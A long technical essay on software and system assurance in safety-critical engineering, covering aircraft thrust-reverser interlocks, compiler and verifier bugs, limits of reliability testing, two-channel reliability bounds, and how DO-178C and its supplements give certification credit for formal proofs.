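During the 2022 landing at Copenhagen, the crew selected reverse thrust, became uncomfortable with the aircraft's attitude and decided to go around. The procedure forbade a go-around at that point, but it could not ensure that a crew would never need one. The Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024) traced what followed to the rule for closing the reversers. One engine's control unit did not receive a ground signal at the same time as the thrust lever moved forward, so that engine's reverser stayed open and the unit held the engine at idle. The other reverser closed and its engine accelerated. The captain struggled to control the aircraft, and the crew shut down the idling engine before landing safely.

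### Hardware, software and override

A set of relays connected to the same switches, with the same rule, would have withheld reverse thrust at Warsaw for just as long as the software did. Building an interlock in hardware instead protects against faults that it would share with the controller it is supposed to restrain. A programming error cannot move a steel bolt, but a software interlock on the controller's own computer may stop working when that computer stalls or its memory is corrupted. The standard cautionary example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which relied on software for protection that earlier models had in hardware. However, software can combine many readings and take account of their timing, which would need a complicated circuit in hardware.

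Independence has to extend to everything both mechanisms rely on, including the sensors, the power supply and the assumptions behind the requirements. Chaining interlocks can easily remove that independence. *Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), a notice to A320 operators from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, warns that the ground spoilers do not extend if either thrust lever remains above idle, and that the automatic brakes do not engage if the spoilers do not extend. One misplaced lever can therefore disable two means of stopping that might look independent when listed separately.

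An override, such as a key, a bypass wire or a software command, reduces blocking errors by letting a person's judgment replace the sensor's reading, but it also lets that person's mistakes cause permitting errors. The Warsaw crew had no override for the spoilers and reversers. One would probably have helped them, because they were right that they needed to brake. But they were wrong about the sensed condition. The investigators found that the first contact had misled them into thinking both main legs were down. A crew that made the same mistake a few metres above a runway could do great harm with an override. An override is easier to justify where the person can check the real condition without the sensor, as when a technician looks into the treatment room.

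### The action and the decision behind it

Engineers sometimes object that an interlock is evidence about actions but not about the decisions that request them. The formula a ⇒ p(s) supports this, since it has no term for who requested the action or why. At Warsaw, compressed legs would have released the reversers whether the approach was well judged or reckless. An interlock also cannot make anyone request a needed action, or prevent a series of permitted actions from adding up to a bad plan.

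Engineers can still learn something about the decisions from a log of refusals. If an interlock refuses forty requests in a year, some of the requests or some of the readings were wrong, and both possibilities deserve investigation. A year without refusals is much weaker evidence of good judgement, because a poor decision-maker may happen to request only permitted actions. The interlock can also affect the decisions, as people come to rely on protection that they imagine it provides. FlightGlobal reported that both pilots at Copenhagen knew the rule about completing the landing but were "convinced" that selecting go-around thrust would close the reversers.

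Defenders of interlocks can reply that it is an advantage for the guarantee not to cover the decision behind a request. Because the guarantee does not depend on the requester, it holds equally for a pilot, a conventional program or a trained model, which is why engineers place guards around learned components. And when the hazard is exactly the blocked action, evidence that the action is blocked is what matters. For example, a door interlock protects someone who walks into the treatment room from the beam even if the treatment software chose the wrong dose, so long as every way of switching on the beam goes through the interlock and the door switch reads correctly. The same interlock does not protect a patient from an overdose when the door is closed.

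This reply is sound, and it applies even to Warsaw. The A320's designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and the interlock prevented it, so the accident does not weaken the evidence for that claim. The two people died because the aircraft could not stop in time, which is a separate hazard. An assurance case for the aircraft could cite the interlock as evidence that the reversers will not open in flight, but it would also have to list the interlock as a possible reason the aircraft might fail to stop on the runway.

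## What a guarantee rests on and how much weight it can carry

An assurance case that cites a type check or an interlock also has to state what the guarantee depends on. Suppose a checking tool accepts an infusion pump's program and reports that the flow rate never exceeds 8 mL/h. The tool examined a text file, but the patient is connected to a motor. An engineer who wants to conclude that the running pump keeps to the limit needs five premises:

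1. The checker is sound, so it accepts only programs that have the property.
2. The formal statement matches the intent. The variable that it limits is the flow that the clinicians want limited.
3. Every translation, from source code to machine code, preserves the property.
4. The hardware behaves as the proof assumes. For example, memory keeps its contents and the program does not run out of it.
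5. No unchecked code can drive the motor by another path.

Everything these premises mention belongs to the trusted base of the pump's guarantee. If a premise is false, the proof may still be valid as mathematics, but it does not apply to the pump. For each of the five premises, researchers have found real tools or programs in which it is false.

### Compilers and checkers

Almost every proof about source code relies on a compiler to preserve the proved properties in the program that runs, so aviation guidance makes property preservation a separate objective. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how reliably C compilers preserve a program's meaning. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. It avoids all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, such as following a null pointer, so each program has exactly one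 correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums they printed. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC mistranslated a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned "true". A pump that compares its flow rate with a limit depends on the same kind of comparison. Engineers often switch off optimisation to avoid compiler bugs, but this bug appeared at every optimisation level.

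CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. Csmith exposed six errors that made it produce wrong code, all in a part the proof did not cover: the front end, which reads the source text and works out implicit conversions between number types. In two further cases, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the proof's model of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected these instructions, so no faulty program resulted. Testing also revealed a handful of crashes, but no errors in the middle stages, which optimise the code and where every other compiler tested had some. About six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the version of CompCert then under development.

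These results describe the compilers of 2011. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover the implicit conversions, partly in response to the bug reports. A comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, describes a later round of testing. CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 added a longer integer type, and Csmith found unhandled cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. These defects resemble an interlock's blocking errors. They did not contradict the theorem, which covers only successful compilations.

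Csmith can also test a checker. The programs it generates take no input and can run in only one way, so an analyser that tracks the possible values of each variable should compute the same checksum as the running program. Frama-C's *Csmith testing* (2012) describes such a campaign against Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code. One bug, in the part that assigns types to expressions, only made the analysis less precise, but the developers thought it could have had worse consequences in another of the platform's tools. Cuoq (2011), in *We have a Csmith-proof framework*, recalls that Csmith had once stopped finding problems in two parts of the platform. Two weeks later, a new version that generated more kinds of code found new problems in both. How much a clean test record shows about a checker therefore depends on how varied the tests were.

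### Three verified distributed systems

A later study looked for errors in larger programs that came with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In these research prototypes, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if a server crashes or the network repeats a message. Their developers had machine-checked proofs that the implementations follow their protocols. Fonseca's team read the code, disturbed the network and the file system during test runs, and found 16 bugs:

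| Layer | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program when the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
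| Protocols | 0 | |

The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could crash or hang a server. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in that layer.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool did the most damage to the guarantee. The tool read the verifier's report only as far as the number of errors and missed a later line about a prover crash. After such a crash, it accepted and built every program, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The logic that checks proofs was not involved. Developers can catch such a fault with little effort by regularly giving the checker a program that should fail.

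One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. IronFleet's code prevented repeated requests from taking effect twice, but when researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, the program still passed. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, since their definition of consistency did not require the protection, and they added a comment to the source code to make that clear.

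One of the crashes occurred in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself for each log entry that another server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory when that server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need. Chapar's developers replied that its consistency guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties they assumed. That is true of the theorem, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so the running system did not meet the assumption.

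The team also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with software that other techniques have checked at the same cost. The study cannot answer this objection, but it does show that the remaining bugs in the verified systems were not where the proofs applied, which agrees with the results for CompCert.

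Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if a programmer makes an error and an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. This helps in estimating the weight of a guarantee. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assessor gives each of the five premises a 1 in 1,000 probability of being false. The probability that at least one is false is then at most the sum, 0.5%, however the premises are related. The probability that the running system lacks the property is lower still, because a false premise does harm only if it hides a real fault.

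In more recent work, language models write some of the proofs, but the proofs rest on largely the same premises. For the C libraries in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, language models wrote the contracts as well as the proofs, so more depends on the premise that the formal statement matches the intent. That premise failed recently in the contract that hid a bug in openHiTLS. Code can also still differ from the verified design it implements. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but Antithesis argues in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that production code is only as solid as the assumptions of its programmers, whether they are people or language models. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion because it sells testing services, but the 2017 results support it.

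### Failure rates too low to test

With so many premises to defend, a developer might prefer to run the system for a long time and count its failures. This works for modest targets. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

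e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/λ.

Showing by testing that software fails no more than 10⁻⁴ times per hour takes 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, it takes 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, in conditions that match real use and with no failures or software changes.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain it with a calculation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures, and each must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for the fleet to complete its life without one.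 The test would therefore take as many flight hours as 300 such fleets accumulate in their lifetimes. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the aviation requirement excludes software faults, so it does not set a numerical target for the software.

Butler and Finelli's NASA Langley paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concludes that no statistical method can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Extrapolating from the improvement seen during debugging does not help, and running several separately written versions helps only if their failures are independent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but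 also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

For systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, testers count demands instead of hours. To claim with 99% confidence that fewer than one demand in 1,000 fails, they need 4,603 tests without a failure, because 0.999^4603 ≈ 0.01. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, rounds this to 5,000 and adds that if the tests reveal ten bugs, the team needs nearer to 20,000 further tests without failure after fixing them. Finding a bug is evidence that there are more, although many programmers assume that each one they find leaves one fewer. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, provided that demands occur in testing with the same probabilities as in real operation and testers can reliably recognise a wrong response.

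A guarantee by construction covers rare inputs as well as common ones. If a proof shows that no input can cause a division by zero, that includes an input that occurs only once in a billion hours. The proof may rest on a false premise, but whether a premise is false is a fixed fact about the system, so an assessor's doubt about it does not grow with each hour of use. This makes guarantees attractive when the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing, though they replace testing only for the failures they cover.

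### Removing one class of failures

Suppose a system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and memory errors cause 70% of that rate. A guarantee that excludes memory errors leaves

10⁻⁴ × (1 − 0.7) = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. The system now fails less than a third as often, a large improvement for one measure, but its failure rate is still 30,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹. To reach that target by excluding classes of failures, the developers would have to exclude classes that account for 99.999% of the original rate.

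Strengthening the proof would barely lower the expected rate. If there is a 1% chance that a false premise makes the guarantee worthless, the expected rate is 3.07 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing that chance to one in a million would lower the rate by only about 0.07 × 10⁻⁵. The developers would do better to work on the other 30%, which the guarantee does not cover.

It is usually hard to find out what share of failures a class of error causes. The National Research Council complains of a pervasive lack of evidence about how often and how severely software fails. Like Rushby, it blames requirements far more than coding errors for software failures, but it attributes the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities to coding errors. A guarantee of memory safety could therefore remove most of the risk of an attack on a networked pump but little of the risk that the pump gives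 a patient the wrong dose.

The subtraction also assumes that no new failures replace the excluded ones. If a range check catches an excessive flow rate and the program stops the motor, the patient gets no drug instead of too much. If that interruption can harm the patient, it belongs in the remaining failure rate.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine the two kinds of evidence, testing for a complex component and proof for a simple one. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that one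 could at least consider the claim that its design has no faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" in Rushby's sense if it would never suffer a critical failure. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

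P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The multiplication assumes that, once p_A and p_B are known, the event "A fails on this demand" is independent of the event "B is imperfect". It does not assume that the two channels fail independently, which experiments with separately written programs have shown to be wrong. Some demands are harder than others, and both programs tend to fail on the hard ones. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard and that each of two ordinary channels fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, 100 times as often as multiplication would predict. Imperfection is different because it does not vary from one demand to the next. B either has a fault or it doesn't, and if p_B is already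 known, a failure of A on a hard demand provides no further information about whether it does.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and B's engineers worked from the same top-level requirements. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability, C, and assume that if they are justified the system always fails. The bound becomes approximately

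P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B now stand for the assessor's estimates.

| C | p_A | p_B | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | about 1 × 10⁻³ |

The second row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example, and the last illustrates serious doubt. The bound adds doubt about shared requirements to the product, so better channels cannot reduce that doubt. In the third row the product is only 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays near 10⁻⁵. In the last row the second channel contributes almost nothing. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim less than 10⁻⁵ for faults common to all channels.

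Such a fault arose in February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit measured the fuel and produced a low-level warning, but the aircraft's warning computer would pass on this warning only if both pump computers had failed. Because the designers had misjudged what counts as a healthy computer, both the fuel control and the low-fuel warning failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

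The bound holds only if either channel can bring the system to a safe state alone and the two share almost no equipment. B must also be perfect with respect to the critical safety properties, rather than the detailed requirements, which are often wrong. For the same reason, Littlewood and Rushby treat a valid proof only as evidence for a low p_B, along with failure-free tests and a careful review of the specification. They consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. A proof that covers only run-time errors would support a much weaker claim, because B could still fail to shut the reactor down. If B fails even once in the final tests, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the channel.

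A second channel also adds blocking errors. Either channel can shut down the reactor needlessly, so the probabilities of these errors add instead of multiplying. An unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money, but a second interlock on the thrust reversers at Warsaw could only have delayed their deployment further.

Later work relaxes parts of this scheme. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) replaces the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one. Littlewood and Povyakalo do not assume that an assessor's beliefs about the channels are independent. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. This result is weaker because it leaves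 up to a 15% chance that the system is worse by an unknown amount.

### Whether a good method is itself evidence

An assessor needs a value for p_B, and developers often cite their methods as evidence, such as using a safe language, following a respected standard and reviewing every line. Jackson argues that nobody yet knows enough about software development to treat the use of a technique as evidence that the product is good. He compares software with cars, for which American authorities record every fatal road accident and collect manufacturers' data on defects, so researchers can work out which design features reduce the risk. Nobody keeps comparable records for software. Developers should therefore claim specific critical properties and support each claim with an argument about the system itself. An independent assessor should be able to check the argument with much less effort than it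 took to construct, and without filling any gaps.

The National Research Council takes the same position, but this is not independent support, since Jackson based his article on the Council's report. The Council also explains why methods that work in factories fail for software. A factory makes the same item repeatedly, so a sample of its products measures the quality of the process and predicts the quality of the rest. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program. The Council calls claims of extraordinary dependability based on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

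Defenders of process standards can point to aviation's record. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the work required by DO-178B, the avionics software standard of the time, is best understood as producing evidence of possible perfection. Software built to its highest levels has flown in roles that require failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they think experience has justified this trust. The Council thinks that much of the standard's benefit may come from the safety culture that its strict requirements encourage. It also accepts that every case needs some process evidence, for instance to show that the software in use is the version that the engineers analysed.

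This reply is a good reason to keep such standards, but it does not show how safe a particular program is. An industry's record is an average, and Littlewood and Rushby themselves warn that a particular system can differ greatly from it. The effect of the prescribed steps is also hard to separate from that of the careful people who carried them out, so another industry might adopt the same steps with worse results. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini list more rigorous use of process evidence among the field's research needs.

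Guarantees by construction are a special case in this dispute. Code review and test coverage are associated with better software, but nobody can state precisely how strongly. A sound analysis guarantees that, if its premises hold, every program it accepts is free of a particular class of failures. Littlewood and Rushby make the same exception when they caution against relying on process. For that class of failures, using the method is evidence about the product, provided the developers can show they applied it to that product. Stating that they wrote the pump's software in SPARK does not show this. A better submission would include the tool's report for the released version, a list of any warnings the developers overrode, and an account of the code the tool did not examine.

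## How aviation gives credit for guarantees

In civil aviation, a developer submits such evidence to obtain certification credit, which means the authority accepts it as meeting a required objective, sometimes in place of a test. The guidance for software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published in 2011. The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as one way to gain approval, but an applicant may propose another.

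### From the aircraft to the object code

The work begins with the whole aircraft. Engineers consider how each function could fail, how serious each failure would be, and what each system must therefore do. They follow a separate guideline, now in its 2023 revision, ARP4754B. At some point they stop analysing a component's internal design for safety and, as Rushby puts it, demand only that it be correct with respect to its requirements. For software, DO-178C applies from that point. A simplified fuel system shows the levels:

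| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Every engine has fuel as long as any tank holds some |
| High-level software requirement | When a feed tank holds less than 1,000 kg, the program transfers fuel from the centre tank |
| Low-level software requirement | The valve function returns "open" if the feed tank is below 1,000 kg and the centre tank is not empty |
| Source code | The text of the valve function |
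| Executable object code | The machine instructions in the fuel computer |

Developers must check each level against the one above it for compliance, meaning that the lower level does what the upper one requires, and traceability, meaning that every requirement leads to some code and all code leads back to a requirement. They also test the object code against both levels of software requirements.

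A type check or a proof that no run-time errors occur contributes to only a small part of this. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a tool vendor's guide, places the absence of run-time errors, along with stack usage and execution time, under one objective, the accuracy and consistency of the source code. AdaCore claims that Ada's language features, including strong typing, help with the same objective and a few others. Such a guarantee makes the source code easier to review but does not replace testing against requirements.

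None of these checks can show that the system requirements are right. If the fuel system needed a threshold of 2,000 kg, the developers could comply with DO-178C at every level and still deliver a dangerous program. The rule that delayed reverse thrust at Warsaw was also a mistake in the system requirements. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that nobody had died because software implemented its requirements incorrectly since the previous edition, DO-178B, came out in 1992. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are consistent with that record, because the software that pushed the nose down did what its requirements specified, using the reading from a single faulty sensor. Rushby thinks the main weakness is in the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements, where one process hands over to the other.

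More objectives apply as the potential harm increases. DO-178B had 28 for level D and 66 for level A. They all concern correctness, whereas the aircraft's safety targets are failure rates, and Rushby complains that the connection between the two has received little attention. He offers a rough conversion:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect).

He guesses from the incidents on record that recent flight software fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which earns no credit under DO-178B but may show that even imperfect software fails with a probability below 10⁻³. If so, the level A work would only need to bring the probability of imperfection down to about 10⁻⁴ to explain the record. These guesses suggest that the objectives alone provide much weaker evidence than the 10⁻⁹ target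 for catastrophic failures implies.

### What DO-333 requires of a proof

DO-178B treated formal methods as an alternative that each applicant had to justify. Much of its text on verification also used the word "test", which made it hard to earn credit for a proof. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333 (RTCA, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011). Applicants can now earn credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, 2017). In return, they have to defend most of the premises that a guarantee rests on.

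The analysis has to be sound, so a tool that finds 99% of overflows does not count as formal analysis.

The formal statement must be a conservative representation of the requirement, meaning that any program that satisfies the statement also satisfies the requirement. If a warning has to sound within 2 seconds, a formal limit of 1.5 seconds is conservative, but 2.5 is not. Engineers have to establish this by review or analysis because the requirement is written in ordinary language. Brown, Delseny and other members of the drafting group warn in their 2010 account of the draft, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, that this may be difficult if the formal version is very different from the informal one. Developers also have to justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.

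These conditions appear in the draft, and AdaCore's guide to the published supplement describes corresponding objectives. Both also include property preservation, because a proof about source code, unlike a test of the object code, cannot reveal compiler errors. Developers can meet this objective in at least three ways.

Developers can avoid language features and compiler options that make it hard to match source code with machine instructions, and then analyse the compiler's output. Airbus did this for its early proofs.

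Developers can also run integration tests with the contracts switched on, as Moy (2017) proposes for SPARK in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*. If the compiler has mistranslated a function whose contract they have proved, the contract should fail during a test. They then repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs, to confirm that the checks did not change the results. The tests cover only a sample of inputs, so they would miss a mistranslation that affects only untested inputs.

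The third way is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues), which describes practice at Airbus in 2018, reports that this removes the need for the usual level A analysis that traces source code to compiled code. The evidence then covers every input, but not errors in the parts of the compiler outside its proof.

For some properties, developers can analyse the object code itself, as Airbus does to calculate worst-case execution time and maximum stack usage.

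### Four conditions in place of coverage

DO-178C also requires testers to show that they have tested enough. The standard measures this by structural coverage, or how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. If a program opens a valve when conditions A and B both hold, three tests are enough: one with both true, one with only A true and one with only B true.

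As Moy and Ledinot explain, coverage analysis reveals weak tests, missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A proof covers all inputs, so measuring which branches it exercised would be pointless. However, it does not reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four conditions, which Airbus met as follows for its proofs of individual functions:

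| Condition | What developers must show | What Airbus did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage of each requirement | The proof covers the whole requirement, and its assumptions hold | Proved each requirement as a formal property and verified every assumption |
| Complete set of requirements | Every input condition has a specified output, and every output has specified input conditions | Used the proof tool to check that each contract covers all inputs, then reviewed by hand whether it specifies every output |
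| No unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs named in the design | Compared the data flow in the code with the design |
| No extraneous code | All code traces to a requirement | Searched for unreachable code in a separate manual review |

The second condition is weaker than its name suggests, because the fuel function can specify an output for every combination of tank levels and still specify the wrong output. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot find all missing requirements.

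The fourth condition changed between draft and publication. The draft version, as Brown and colleagues give it, covers dead code, which can never run, and deactivated code, which developers have deliberately switched off. The published version covers extraneous code, which is any code that does not trace to a requirement, including unintended functions that can run. Under DO-333, developers are to look for it by "review or analysis (other than formal)". Moy and Ledinot explain that no program can decide in every case whether a piece of code is reachable. A tool with a tolerable number of false alarms would therefore have to miss some extraneous code, which would make it unsound, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. So a person has to read the code even when a proof covers everything that can run.

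### Which tests remain

Developers who meet these conditions may drop low-level tests of the requirements they have proved, including tests with normal inputs and robustness tests, which use abnormal ones. DO-333 also allows proofs against high-level requirements, but Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language and continued to test them.

The program must still be tested on its real computer. Brown and colleagues stated in 2010 that testing would always be mandatory and the primary means of verifying object code. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation of a later draft, repeats that some testing is always necessary. Under the published supplement, formal methods leave the objectives for object code unchanged and add to the checks on the verification itself, according to *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a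 paper by the standards bodies' user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software. The object code must still be compatible with the target computer, which a proof about source code cannot establish.

Most projects have some functions that developers cannot prove, perhaps because the code is too complex or partly in another language. AdaCore recommends "hybrid verification" for these. Its tool proves each function separately and assumes that every function it calls meets its contract. If developers have tested a called function but not proved it, the caller's proof depends on those tests. The 2011 presentation required conventional structural coverage wherever any testing helped to show that the object code complied. Airbus applies this rule function by function, so each function has either a proof or tests with the usual coverage.

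### Why a compiling program is not enough

Another supplement, DO-332, deals with object-oriented programs, where type safety alone can give false confidence. A class describes a kind of object and its operations, and a subclass describes a more specific kind. AdaCore gives the example of a landing procedure that accepts any aircraft, waits until it is on the ground, opens its doors and lets the passengers out. The program chooses the version of "open doors" for that aircraft only at run time. This is called dynamic dispatch.

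The general contract for "open doors" has the precondition that the aircraft is on the ground and the postcondition that the doors are open. Suppose programmers later add a jet subclass, whose doors may open only when the engines are off, and a balloon subclass, whose doors only unlock, so passengers must push them open. Both versions have the correct name and parameter types, so the program compiles. The compiler also guarantees that every aircraft has a version of "open doors". But a procedure that relies on the general contract may try to open a jet's doors while its engines are running, or send a balloon's passengers towards closed doors.

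The rule that both subclasses break is the Liskov substitution principle, which says that an object of a subclass must be usable wherever the program expects one of the parent class. For contracts, this means:

- parent's precondition ⇒ subclass's precondition
- subclass's postcondition ⇒ parent's postcondition

The jet breaks the first rule, because being on the ground does not imply that the engines are off. The balloon breaks the second, because unlocked doors are not necessarily open.

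Ordinary tests can miss such errors because testers derive the tests from each class's own requirements. AdaCore's *Ensure Local Type Consistency (OOP07)* shows this with a square as a subclass of a rectangle. Setting a square's width also changes its height, and a test based on the square's requirements would pass. But code written for rectangles may rely on the height staying the same.

DO-332 therefore adds the objective of local type consistency, which is to verify that all type substitutions are safe. As LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, explains, developers can meet it in any of three ways:

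- Prove that every subclass obeys the substitution principle.
- Run all the parent's tests on each subclass that can replace it.
- At each call, test every version of the operation that the program could select, which is known as pessimistic testing.

A proof covers all inputs but depends on the contracts. If the general contract did not mention that the doors must be open, the balloon would pass. The parent's tests check only a sample of inputs, but they may include an expectation that nobody put in a contract. Pessimistic testing needs no theory of substitution, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 5 kinds of aircraft and 40 calls, there are 200 combinations to test. LDRA considers running the parent's tests the most practical choice for most teams.

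The word "local" means that a subclass has to be substitutable only at calls the program actually makes, which limits the work. If a program only calls "take off" on aircraft, the jet's stricter rule for its doors does not matter. Because the evidence depends on the calls in this version of the program, developers would have to check again if they added a call to "open doors".

### Credit for partitions and tools

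Partitioning memory and processing time lets developers build each program on a shared computer to its own level of rigour. Without partitioning, a cabin program that shared a computer with flight controls would have to meet level A, because a stray write or an endless loop in it could disable them. The partitioning mechanism itself has to meet the level of the most critical program it protects.

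Regulators limit how far this credit extends. DO-297, the guidance for shared avionics computers, requires robust partitioning, but developers must also show that each function works alone and on a fully loaded computer. Partitioned programs can still send each other incorrect messages. The FAA approves only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from interactions between supposedly separate systems. Rushby cites an incident in which the wing slats retracted during take-off because of false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched.

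Tools earn credit through qualification, a process that shows that a tool is fit for a specific use. DO-178C sets the rigour by the damage that an error in the tool could do, from TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level, to TQL-5:

| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, as with a code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
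| It checks software, and its result also lets developers reduce a different verification or development step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only automates a check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Developers who use a qualified code generator don't have to check the code against the model it was generated from. At Dassault, for example, the generator's qualification was the evidence that the source code had no data flow that was absent from the model, which is the third of the four conditions in DO-333. The qualification did not show that the model was right. Qualifying a compiler takes so much effort that few projects do it, which is one reason DO-178C requires so much testing of object code.

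Proof tools are large programs and can be difficult to qualify. To reduce this work, Wagner and colleagues studied having the tool write out its proof as a certificate that a separate program checks, so that only the checker would need qualification. An error in the proof tool could then delay the developers, but it could not produce a false guarantee unless the checker also had a fault.

### Proof at Airbus and Dassault

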